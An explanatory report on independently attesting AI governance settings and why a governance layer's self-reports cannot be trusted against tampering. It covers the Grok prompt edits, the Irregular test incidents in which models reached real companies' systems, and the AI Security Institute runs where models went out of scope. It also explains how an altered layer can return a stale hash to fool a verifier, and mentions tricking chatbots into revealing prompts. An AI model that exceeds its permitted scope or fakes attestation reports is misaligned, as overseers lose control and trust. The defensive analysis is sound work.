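# Independent attestation of AI governance configuration and the problem of trusting the verifier

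## What is an AI governance configuration, and what does it mean to attest it?

Companies that deploy AI systems usually surround the model with software that applies rules, blocks some outputs, sends certain actions to a person for approval and keeps a log. This software is the governance layer. The governance configuration is the group of settings that determine what the layer does: the text of the rules, numerical thresholds, the prompts that instruct the model, exceptions, the versions of the models and classifiers in use, and the options that control what the log keeps. A policy version is one identified state of the configuration, with an author, an approver and a period in force.

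Changing an AI system's settings can change what it does even when the model stays the same. An agent is an AI system that plans steps and calls tools, such as a payment service, to carry them out. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, which proposes a machine-readable format for such settings, points out that two agents built on one model will behave differently under different rules. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, locate an agent's identity in its system prompt, its access to tools and its credentials, all of which someone can change without touching the model. So a customer or regulator who wants to know what an agent was permitted to do last Tuesday needs last Tuesday's settings, which usually only the operator can see. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, and the difficulty is getting one about the settings that an outsider has good reason to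 believe.

### An insurer with two policy versions

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims. Policy version 41 allows the agent to pay up to 500 dollars without human approval. Version 42 raises that limit to 5,000 dollars and changes nothing else. A claim for 1,800 dollars goes to a claims handler under version 41, but under version 42 the agent can pay it before anyone has looked at the file.

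Real insurers are close to this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system of seven agents, launched in Australia in July 2025, that processes claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for spoiled food. A human still makes every payout decision. Allianz goes further in German pet insurance, where it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

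Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a compact way to write such a rule down. Koch's preprint turns each control into a tuple

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$$

where *a* is whoever acts, *x* the kind of action, *r* the resource or outside effect, *φ* the condition, *δ* the decision, *ε* the evidence to produce and *o* the accountable owner. For the insurer, *a* is the claims agent, *x* a payment, *r* the claims account, *δ* "allow, otherwise send to a handler", *ε* a signed decision record and *o* the head of claims. Version 42 changes *φ* from "amount ≤ 500" to "amount ≤ 5,000" and leaves the other six entries alone.

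### The parts of a governance layer and their settings

The insurer's limit would most naturally sit in a policy engine, the component that compares each proposed action with written rules and returns a decision. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one that runs outside the agent's code. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each of the agent's tool calls and evaluates it before the tool runs. A rule specifies who may act, what they may do, on which resource and under what condition. The engine permits a request only if a "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. In that document's example, the stated requirement is refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts `< 500`, so it doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500.

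Policy engines also have settings outside the rules. Someone must attach the engine to the right gateway and choose its mode. AWS's *Policy Overview* lists two modes: ENFORCE, which applies the engine's decision to the call, and LOG_ONLY, which records the decision but lets the call through regardless.

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores text or images for unwanted content. Its operator chooses what it should look for. AWS's *CreateGuardrail*, for example, lets the operator select categories such as hate, violence and prompt attack (text meant to subvert the model's instructions) and list forbidden topics. The operator also sets a strength for each category. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a filter on "low" blocks only content that the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence, while a filter on "high" also blocks content rated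 harmful with medium or low confidence. Operators may also be able to choose when the check runs. OpenAI lets developers run guardrails in parallel with the agent, which saves time but allows the agent to start work that the check may later reject.

An approval gate pauses the agent until a person approves an action. In OpenAI's software for building agents, a developer can mark a tool as always needing approval, or supply a function that checks the parameters of each call to determine whether it needs approval. An insurer could put its 500-dollar limit in that function instead of in a policy engine. The software also has an "always approve" option that, according to OpenAI's documentation, stores a decision for future calls, so one approval can cover calls that no person sees.

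A monitor checks events as they accumulate and raises an alarm. Mavračić lists its settings, including the events and data fields to collect, the detectors and their thresholds, how many days to keep the data and how often someone must review it. His format can also include performance limits that trigger an audit when breached. It records an approver, a justification and an expiry for every exception, as well as the sign-offs required to change the rules themselves.

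Any later check depends on the logger's record, and the logger's settings can leave much out of it. Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, can send a record of each decision to a remote server. Its documentation, *Decision Logs*, describes masking rules that erase or overwrite sensitive fields, drop rules that leave out whole classes of decisions, and a rate limit above which the engine discards events. A masked record lists the fields that were masked, but a dropped decision leaves no record. One of the documented drop rules omits every request to a particular service that the engine allowed, so an insurer that copied the pattern would log the payments it refused but not the ones it made.

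The boundary of the layer is partly a matter of choice, so anyone who attests "the configuration" must first decide what it includes. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a reference model for companies, also includes the rules on which documents an AI system may retrieve and what it may remember. In practice, the settings are seldom in one file. Mavračić describes rules scattered across policy documents, system configurations and notes in code.

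### A hash and a signature, for one changed number

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. The files for versions 41 and 42 differ by a single zero, yet their hashes would differ in about half of the 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A checker who has the hash of version 41 can hash the file on the running system and compare the two hashes without reading the policy.

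A measurement is a hash of code or settings, taken to detect changes. The reference value is the measurement that the approved configuration should produce. A mismatch between the two shows that something changed, but not how much. An extra space at the end of a line alters the hash as thoroughly as a tenfold rise in the payment limit, so a person still has to compare the files. The hash also covers only its input. If the insurer hashes the rule file but stores the engine's mode elsewhere, someone can switch the mode from ENFORCE to LOG_ONLY and the hash will still match, even though the limit is no longer enforced.

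A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to share. Signing software combines the private key with the hash of the message to make the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check that the three match. Suppose the head of claims signs version 41. If somebody then adds a zero to the 500-dollar limit, the check fails. A passing check shows that her key was used to sign this exact file. It doesn't show whether she read the file, whether the limit is sensible, or whether the agent runs under it. A thief with a copy of her private key can also produce signatures that pass.

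### Approved, loaded, applied, working

When a company tells a customer that a policy is "in place", the customer may take this to mean that someone with authority approved a specific version of the policy, that the governance layer loaded that version, that the layer applied it to a particular request, or that it works. Each of these claims can be true while another is false, and each requires different evidence.

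The evidence of approval is a signed record that identifies the approver, the date and the exact version approved. The exact version matters because the text people review is often different from the code a machine runs. For example, AWS offers a service that converts a plain-English rule about refunds into policy code, and tells users to verify that the result matches their requirements. A manager who signs only the English rule has not approved the code, so her signature should cover the hash of the file that the engine will run.

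An approved version may go unused. AWS's *Test your guardrail* warns that a new version of a guardrail has no effect on an application until someone sets the application to use it. Evidence that a version is loaded has to come from the running system, because the folder where the company keeps its approved files doesn't show what is loaded. The Open Policy Agent engine can send status messages with the active revision of each set of rules and the time of its last successful activation. These messages help catch honest mistakes, but they are weak against tampering because the engine is reporting on itself and an altered engine could send the same messages.

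An investigator can check the decision log to see whether the layer applied the policy to a particular claim. An Open Policy Agent record holds the revision of the rules, the input, the result and the time, and Sure would add a reason code and the owner of any exception. Where a person had to agree, Koch calls for an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and an approval log that nobody can alter, using the example of a purchasing agent with an approval gate at 5,000 euros. For the 1,800-dollar claim, the investigator should find version 41, the amount, the decision to refer the claim and the handler's approval.

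Even that record can mislead if the engine's decision was never enforced. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a test in which a 2,000-dollar refund went through and the tool reported success, although the policy should have denied it. So the investigator also needs to know the engine's mode at the time and, better still, to have the payment ledger, which shows when the money moved.

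The claim that the policy works is a different kind of claim because it concerns consequences. Koch would measure how many harmful actions a control catches and how many harmless ones it blocks, and would check whether it can take account of a sequence of actions. The insurer's limit, as written, can't do this, so ten payments of 490 dollars to one fraudulent claimant all pass under version 41, each with a perfect decision record. Drawing on earlier work, Koch notes that proof that a guardrail ran is not proof of safety. Otsuka and colleagues similarly conclude that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Tests, loss figures and incident reviews can support the claim that a policy works, while cryptography can only protect those results from later alteration.

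### Two senses of attestation

Engineers and auditors use the word "attestation" differently. In the machine sense, a component signs a measurement of a system's exact state at one moment. It can do this automatically and as often as anyone wants. In the audit sense, a person or firm examines an organisation and signs a statement about it, for instance that from January to June the insurer raised payment limits only with the approval its procedures require. An auditor can examine matters that have no hash, such as whether the approver had authority to approve, but usually works from samples and may arrive months later.

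Attestation by either a machine or a person can be self-attestation. Open Policy Agent's status message is a machine example. A human example is in Sure's list of records for an audit, which includes an attestation by the business owner, the manager responsible for the system under review. Attestation is independent when it rests on more than the word of the party or component whose configuration is in question. A separate hardware component might sign a measurement of the governance layer for an outsider to check, or an outside audit firm might compare the insurer's approvals with its decision log and ledger. Cryptography alone does not make attestation independent, because the insurer can put a valid signature on a false statement about itself.

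### Attester, verifier and relying party

The usual vocabulary for machine attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9334, an informational document and not an internet standard. The document defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence about its own state. The verifier judges that evidence against reference values and a set of rules called the appraisal policy, and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide what to do.

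In the insurer's case, the attester is the server that runs the governance layer. Birkholz and colleagues divide an attester into a target environment, here the governance layer with its settings, and an attesting environment that measures the target and signs the evidence. The relying party could be a reinsurer, which has agreed to cover part of the insurer's losses only while the agent's limit stays at 500 dollars, or a regulator. The verifier is a program that compares the server's measurement with the hash of version 41, and the insurer, the reinsurer or an outside firm could run it. Either the server collects the verifier's result and presents it to the reinsurer, like a passport, or the reinsurer forwards the server's evidence to the verifier, as an employer would for a background check.

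Other roles support these three. A reference value provider supplies the expected measurement. Here, that would be the insurer's claims department, which knows what it approved. An endorser, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the attesting environment can measure and sign reliably. A verifier owner writes the appraisal policy.

RFC 9334 allows one entity to hold several roles, so the reinsurer should examine how the insurer has assigned them. If the insurer both runs the verifier and supplies the reference value, it can load version 42, replace the expected hash with that version's hash, and obtain a positive result. The measurement would be accurate and every signature valid, but the reinsurer would be covering an agent that pays out 5,000 dollars at a time.

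## How do the settings in force come to differ from the approved ones?

An insurer might cheat by loading version 42 and swapping the reference hash, but the cases companies have documented look more like lapses. For example, an employee edits a prompt, or two firms understand the same test set-up differently. Several of the companies learned of the difference only because someone else pointed it out.

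### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on Musk's social network X. In February 2025 Grok briefly left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said that a rogue employee had instructed it to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. According to the news report *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, xAI reverted the change as soon as users began to point it out. The people who caught it were reading Grok's answers, not its settings.

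The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to an xAI post that Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reproduces. Someone xAI didn't name altered the prompt of the bot that replies on X, and Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked. xAI admitted, in a statement that IT-Online quotes, that the change had bypassed its code review for prompts. xAI's post treats the incident as confined to a single day, so the altered prompt probably ran for hours.

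Exact times help to identify which answers a bad setting affected. Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the change of 14 May was responsible. A log of the prompt version used for each answer would show whether the altered prompt was in force at the time.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and a log of changes on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems miss.

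In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies on X. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, separate from the language model. It said the update was live for 16 hours, during which deprecated code made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI said it had removed the code and restructured the system, and would publish the bot's new prompt. If the team promised in May was working by then, the update still stayed live for most of a day.

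### Why a published prompt is weak evidence

Publishing a prompt lets readers object to its instructions and compare them with the chatbot's behaviour. But the file on GitHub is a copy. xAI's servers read the live prompt from a location its engineers choose, and editing it there doesn't change the public file. If the repository had existed on 14 May, the person who bypassed the review could have changed the live prompt without changing the public one.

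A prompt file also covers only part of what reaches the model. The fault xAI described in July was in code that runs before the bot answers, and an accurate copy of the prompt might not include that code. Outsiders sometimes get a prompt from the running system by manipulating a chatbot into revealing it, as *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* mentions. That is closer to evidence of the settings in force, though a chatbot can misquote its instructions or make them up.

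### Test environments with internet access

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, uses simulated networks to test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that one of its models had reached outside organisations' real systems during one of Irregular's tests, because the test environment had an internet connection it was not supposed to have.

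The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its model, Claude, in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew. The earliest incidents date from April, and the mistake went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a separate escape on 21 July. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day.

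Irregular told the other companies about it. OpenAI (2026) received notice on 29 July, and its models had also been running under a prompt that denied them internet access. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that put one of Meta's models online. Irregular told NPR (2026) that Meta's case was the same kind as Anthropic's. Meta has given much less detail, and ComplexDiscovery noted in August that it had released no full incident report.

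Google's test took place in May and should have run in a simulated environment. Irregular told the affected laboratories in late July, but Google confirmed the incident only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That reason concerns the model, which Google says stopped by itself. The network setting was still wrong, and nobody outside the companies could have known.

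Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the company's logs did not reveal the problem. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns into a run. The logs of a hacking test are also expected to be full of attacks, and customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. These conditions make it hard to detect a bad setting from a model's behavior. Testing the setting directly would have been much easier, by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the run. Anthropic lists a check of all internet access paths among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner.

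The approved setting is less clear. Irregular says internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. A misunderstanding between two companies suggests they had no single agreed document to check the machines against. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers.

An approved configuration can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. Irregular gave the target of one test a fictional company name that turned out to match a real domain, and its staff missed the match in their initial review. Since people register new domains all the time, a name that is unused at review may belong to someone by the time the test runs, and Irregular says it needs to revalidate its tests before each run.

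Irregular also argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. He is right about the organisations whose systems were affected, but the configuration failure does seem to have been largely one fault. That should worry the customers more, because four large laboratories relied on the same tester and all inherited its mistake.

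In a British case from the same weeks, the setting in force was the approved one, so a configuration check would have passed, but some models still went outside the permitted scope. The government's AI Security Institute began an evaluation on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went out of scope, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another laboratory's models. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection. The institute suspects that a gap in the instructions contributed, since nobody had told the agents explicitly what they could use the internet for.

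### A classification of configuration failures

Someone with authority decides on a setting, someone else reviews it, and a copy goes out to the systems it is meant for. Those systems load it, and the operator tells others what is running. Each step can go wrong, and the failures fall into six classes.

| Class | Documented case | Record that would expose it | Would an honest internal check be enough? |
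|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised change: someone without authority alters the live settings | Grok, February and May 2025, on xAI's account | A log of every change to the live settings, matched to approvals | Yes, if the person who made the change doesn't run the check |
| Authorised but unreviewed change: the owner agrees, but nobody examines the new version | Possibly Grok, July 2025 | A review record tied to the exact version released | Yes, for finding that the review is missing; judging the change takes a proper review |
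| Outdated copy: a system runs on settings or code that should have been retired | Grok, July 2025, in part | The version on each running system, beside the current approved version | Yes |
| Wrong scope: a setting that suits one system applies to another | Irregular's test environments | An agreed list of systems and their settings, with the result of a connection test | Yes, if both companies agree on the list |
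| Silent failure to load: the approved version never takes effect and no alarm sounds | None of the cases above | The time and version of the last successful activation | Yes, if the check reads the running system |
| Deliberate misstatement: the operator knows what is running and claims otherwise | None established | Evidence that the operator cannot create or alter alone | No |

Some of these placements are uncertain. xAI called the employee in the February case "rogue", but only in May did it promise to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. If the employee had permission to edit the prompt alone, the February case belongs under authorised but unreviewed changes. For July, xAI blamed an update but didn't call it unauthorised. Perhaps nobody reviewed the update properly. If reviewers did examine and approve it, the settings in force were the approved ones and the reviewers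 misjudged them, which comparing versions can't detect.

The Irregular case fits best under wrong scope, because internet access is a legitimate setting for some of its tests but was on in tests that should have had none. Even a check run honestly could have missed this if Irregular's own file for the test had listed internet access as "on". A program comparing the machines with the file would have reported a match while Anthropic was still telling its model there was no connection. The check needs a reference value that both Irregular and Anthropic have approved.

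A policy file can fail to load without anyone noticing. In the insurer example, the company goes back from version 42 to version 41 after a run of fraudulent claims, but the new file is missing a bracket. The policy engine rejects the file and keeps using version 42. The folder of approved policies shows a 500-dollar limit and the managers believe it is in force, but the agent continues to pay out up to 5,000 dollars. Anyone who read the engine's status messages would see the problem. A similar problem occurs with outdated copies, as AWS warns that a new guardrail version does nothing until someone sets the application to use it.

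In most of the classes, then, an honest internal check would have been enough. That is a good reason to try simple measures, such as comparing the live prompt with the last reviewed one every few minutes or testing a network connection before a run, before paying for an outside verifier. But a check run by a component that someone has tampered with may report whatever that person likes. The known cases are also skewed toward conspicuous failures, because a prompt that makes a chatbot rant in public will be noticed, while an operator that quietly misstates a payment limit may never be caught.

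Outsiders also cannot easily rule out that a company has deliberately misstated what it approved. The evidence that the Grok changes of February and May were unauthorised is xAI's own statement. A company that had approved an embarrassing instruction would also have reason to blame a rogue employee. Nothing public shows that xAI did this, but an honest company in its position would benefit from a record that outsiders could check, because it could then prove that it had approved a different prompt.

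### How common are missing records?

None of these cases gives a rate of configuration error. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model got into somebody's systems. That figure counts only the runs in which the open connection led to harm. The setting may have been wrong in many more runs where the model never used the connection.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, propose a governance architecture, which nobody has yet built or tested, to fix what they call an "attestation deficit". In support, they cite what looks like a measured rate of missing records: a survey in which 50% of organisations could not produce a complete AI access record within one business day. They credit the survey to Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling and logging exchanges of sensitive data, and the Ponemon Institute, a research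 firm.

The figure appears in Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), whose executive summary names a different partner, Centiment. In the second quarter of 2026, Kiteworks surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, 92% of them at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Asked how long it would take to produce a complete record of AI data access, 17% said within an hour, 33% within a business day and 40% within a week, while 10% said they could not produce one at all. By their own answers, half could meet the one-day deadline.

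Elsewhere in the same report, however, Kiteworks says that 27% can produce an AI audit record within a business day and 73% cannot. The two sets of figures can't both be right if they answer the same question. The 73% is also exactly what Kiteworks had forecast the previous December, which may be a coincidence or a number carried over by mistake.

The respondents also may not have known how quickly their organisation could produce a complete record, since 49% of them could not identify its log management platform without asking a colleague. Some of those who said they "cannot" produce a record may have had little to record, because only 64% of the organisations had AI in production and Kiteworks calculates its percentages from all 459 respondents unless it notes otherwise.

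The survey shows that many people at large organisations report that their AI records are slow to assemble or incomplete. It doesn't support 50% as a measured rate, and it comes from a vendor with an interest in a bad result. The question was also about data access, not configuration. An insurer could list every file its agent opened on a given day and still not know what the payment limit was. The survey's closest evidence on configuration is the Kiteworks summary's figure that 74% cannot log which version of an AI model produced a given output. That figure has the same weaknesses, and it covers only the model version, not the rules or thresholds applied to the model.

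## Can a governance layer verify its own configuration?

A governance layer can check its own settings well enough to catch most accidental errors, but its report cannot prove the settings are correct if the layer itself may have been tampered with, because an altered layer can produce the same report as an intact one.

### What self-checks catch

The simplest self-check compares the settings in use with a stored baseline. The insurer's layer could hash its loaded rules every few minutes and compare the result with the hash of version 41. If version 41 had failed to load because of a missing bracket, the hashes would differ and the layer would raise an alert. Engineers call an unnoticed departure from the baseline "drift". The check has to hash the rules in memory, not the file on disk, and should include the engine's mode.

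Start-up tests catch different mistakes. Before the layer accepts its first claim, it can confirm that the rule file is readable, that the engine is in ENFORCE mode and that the log server accepts a record. The operator has to decide what happens if a test fails. If the layer starts anyway with a warning, the agent may run for days without working rules, but blocking start-up halts the insurer's claims work until someone repairs the layer.

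Test requests exercise the whole path. The insurer could submit a fictitious claim for 1,800 dollars, payable to a dummy account, and confirm that it reaches a claims handler. If the agent pays it, there is a fault, such as the wrong version, the wrong mode or an engine attached to the wrong gateway. A test claim for exactly 500 dollars would also reveal a rule written with "less than" where the approved policy uses "up to". A hash comparison can't find that error if the approved file contains it.

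A layer can also look for contradictions in its own log. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes that the component enforcing the rules re-examine its log after every entry. The component would flag an action that the agent had not declared in advance, a human decision without a recorded request, or a reference to an authorisation that doesn't exist. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, so it has no formal standing.

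All of these checks assume that the fault is in the settings and that the checking code still works. Both were probably true of Grok in May 2025, when, according to xAI, someone edited a prompt.

### The false-report argument

Suppose that every morning the reinsurer requests the hash of the loaded rules from the insurer's layer and expects $h_{41}$, the hash of version 41. An intact layer computes the hash of whatever it has loaded. If it has loaded version 42 by mistake, it sends $h_{42}$ and the reinsurer sees the problem.

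Now suppose someone with control of the server loads version 42 and edits the reporting function to return a stored copy of $h_{41}$ instead of computing a hash. The edit takes about one line of code. The reinsurer receives the same 64 characters that an intact layer running version 41 would send. If it has only those characters, it cannot tell the two cases apart.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

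$$\frac{P(\text{altered} \mid h_{41})}{P(\text{intact} \mid h_{41})} = \frac{P(h_{41} \mid \text{altered})}{P(h_{41} \mid \text{intact})} \times \frac{P(\text{altered})}{P(\text{intact})}$$

Here "intact" means an intact layer running version 41, and "altered" means a layer running version 42 with the edited function. Both send $h_{41}$ every time, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the report doesn't change the odds. If the reinsurer put the odds of tampering at 1 to 99 before the report, it should still do so afterwards. The report does rule out an intact layer that loaded version 42 by accident, so self-reports are useful against lapses.

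Several obvious repairs fail because an altered layer can still give the answers an unaltered one would. A signature doesn't help if the layer holds the signing key, because the altered code can use the key too. The reinsurer could send a fresh random number $n$ each morning and ask for $H(n \,\|\, \text{rules})$, the hash of the number joined to the rules. This stops the layer from replaying yesterday's answer, but the altered layer can keep a copy of version 41 on disk and hash $n$ with that. If the reinsurer asks for the whole file, the layer can send the same copy.

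Test requests provide somewhat better evidence. An altered layer can apply version 41 to any claim it recognises as a test and version 42 to the rest, so tests need to look like real claims. If they do, the layer must either handle them correctly or risk being detected. Even then, the insurer learns only about the cases it tested.

Sato writes, "A compromised kernel cannot self-attest its own recovery." The kernel is the component that enforces the rules. Sato's draft requires an outside service to sign the record that the component has returned to a known state after a failed integrity check. But this requirement covers only one type of event. Sato concedes that an attacker who runs code inside a component without hardware protection can sign false records without extracting the key. Those could include a record that lifts the component's own suspension, and it would pass every check in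 the draft.

A companion draft, *Kernel Identity and Attestation for Governing Enforcement Components* (Sato, 2026), describes a case very close to that of version 42. An attacker changes the policies while the system runs, and the component keeps presenting an old signed manifest of what it has loaded. To prevent this, the draft requires the component to issue a new manifest before it applies new policies. This rule protects against careless updates more than against an attacker inside the component, because an altered component could skip it.

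The argument holds only if the attacker controls the code that writes the report. Someone who can only edit a prompt doesn't have that control, and a self-check may well expose the edit. The argument also applies only to the report. If a bank keeps the payment ledger, the ledger will show an 1,800-dollar payment that no handler approved, whatever rules the layer reports.

### Anderson's reference monitor

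Computer security researchers met this problem long before AI. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared that one of them might write a program to seize control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. A policy engine that intercepts an agent's tool calls does much the same job.

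Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. It must be tamper-proof because a mechanism that users can alter protects nothing. In a governance layer, this requirement has to cover the settings as well as the code, because raising a limit from 500 to 5,000 defeats it as thoroughly as removing the engine that enforces it.

The second requirement determines what belongs inside the boundary. Anderson argues that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. At the insurer, this would apply to an administrator's console that can raise the payment limit without approval. An attestation that covers the engine but not the console would miss the easiest way to change the rules.

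The mechanism's size matters because someone has to establish that it works in every case. Anderson's example is a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, even when it was acting for a user. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would include another 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

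Many AI governance layers have a worse version of this problem. A guardrail classifier is usually a neural network, which nobody can test on every possible input, so a layer that contains such a network can't meet Anderson's third requirement as a whole. A short program that only hashes the layer's settings might meet it, which is a good reason to separate the code that measures the configuration from the code that applies it.

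Anderson's design relies on people, not the monitor itself, to certify the monitor. They prove that the model of the system is secure and then demonstrate that the implementation matches the model. Anderson was also sceptical of testing by "tiger teams", groups who try to break into a system, because the system's security is still unknown if they fail. When the insurer is worried about tampering, it should read a month of passed test claims in the same way.

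### Thompson's compiler

Even a small program that people have read line by line may not do what its source code specifies. Another program, the compiler, translates the source code into the instructions that the machine runs. Anderson warned that a compiler might contain a "trap-door", and asked for compilers that were certified free of trap-doors or whose output people could check independently.

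Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a trap-door could survive inspection. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture, describes a compiler that recognises the source code of the Unix login program and, whenever it compiles that program, adds an instruction to accept a password known to the attacker. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this addition, so Thompson makes the compiler also recognise its own source code and insert both additions whenever it compiles a new copy of itself.

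The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and then deletes both additions from the source code. The installed compiler still contains them, and when someone uses it to compile the clean source, the result is another compiler with both additions. A reviewer could read the source code of both the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

Suppose the insurer publishes the source code of its governance layer, and an auditor confirms that the reporting function hashes the loaded rules. If the compiler replaces that function with one that returns $h_{41}$, the reinsurer still gets a false report, even if the team that wrote the layer did nothing wrong. Checking the source code is therefore no substitute for checking the running program. A similar substitution could also happen below the compiler, and Thompson mentions processor microcode as one possible place.

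An annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions one way to detect such a compiler, from a later doctoral dissertation. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the outcome with the suspect compiler bit by bit. A match rules out the hidden additions, unless the second compiler contains the same ones. The method works because some of the evidence comes from a program that the attacker didn't alter. The checker still has to trust the second compiler and the machine that makes the comparison. Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

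### Why Gödel's theorem doesn't settle the matter

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which people sometimes cite as proof that no system can verify itself, concerns formal theories, meaning sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving statements from them. Let $T$ be a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The theorem says that $T$ cannot prove $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, the statement in the language of $T$ that no contradiction follows from $T$'s axioms.

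Whether the insurer's server is running version 41 is a much easier question, because an ordinary program can answer it by computing one hash of a finite file. Self-reference doesn't prevent this. Thompson's lecture begins with programs that print their own source code, and a program that can do that can also compute a hash of it. An intact governance layer can therefore determine its own configuration. The problem, which is unrelated to Gödel's theorem, is that an altered layer can send the same answer.

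Gödel's theorem may come up because a governance layer verifying its own configuration resembles a theory proving its own consistency. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent, so such a proof would be poor evidence for anyone who doubted the theory. That point is elementary and doesn't need Gödel. The theorem would also be a misleading guide to remedies, because it suggests that checking a theory takes a stronger one, whereas a very simple outside program can check a very complicated governance layer if it gets a true measurement.

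### Software-based attestation by timing

A checker can get a true measurement without special hardware by timing the answer. Researchers proposed this in the mid-2000s in schemes such as SWATT, for small embedded devices, and Pioneer, for ordinary computers. The checker sends a random number, which the device uses to read its own memory in an unpredictable order and compute a checksum. To return the correct checksum, a device with altered code has to keep a clean copy of the original and redirect each read to it. Each redirection takes a little time, so the checksum arrives late.

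If the checksum involves $N$ reads and each redirection takes an extra time $d$, the altered device is late by about $Nd$. With 50 million reads and an extra nanosecond per read, the delay is 50 milliseconds. The check works only if that delay is larger than the normal variation in the device's speed and the connection. It also requires knowing the exact hardware and being sure that nobody can write a faster version of the checksum, which is difficult to prove. Finally, the device must get no outside help, because a faster machine elsewhere could compute the answer for it.

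Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009), in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, attacked schemes of this type. One of their two general attacks uses a return-oriented rootkit, malicious software assembled from fragments of the legitimate code already on the device. The other compresses the legitimate code to make room for malicious code. The researchers also developed specific attacks on SWATT and a related family of schemes, ran all of the attacks on commercially available sensors, and argued that the schemes would be hard to fix. Other researchers contested some of these findings.

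Surminski's later dissertation presents RealSWATT, a software-based attestation scheme for embedded devices that have to respond within strict time limits. But *Practical analysis framework for software-based attestation scheme* observes that designing these protocols has proved error-prone. Software-based attestation is also a poor fit for a governance layer on a rented cloud server, because the reinsurer may not know which processor the layer runs on, network delays vary, and the insurer can easily rent a second machine to compute the answers.

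### Measured boot

Measured boot avoids the timing problem by having something else measure the layer before it can run. When a computer starts, it runs a series of programs, each of which loads the next. Under measured boot, each program hashes the next one and records the hash in a protected register before handing over control. The register is usually in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate security chip or an equivalent function built into another chip.

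Software can't write a value of its choice to the register. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then updates the register by the formula

$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

where $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256 and $\|$ means that the two values are joined end to end.

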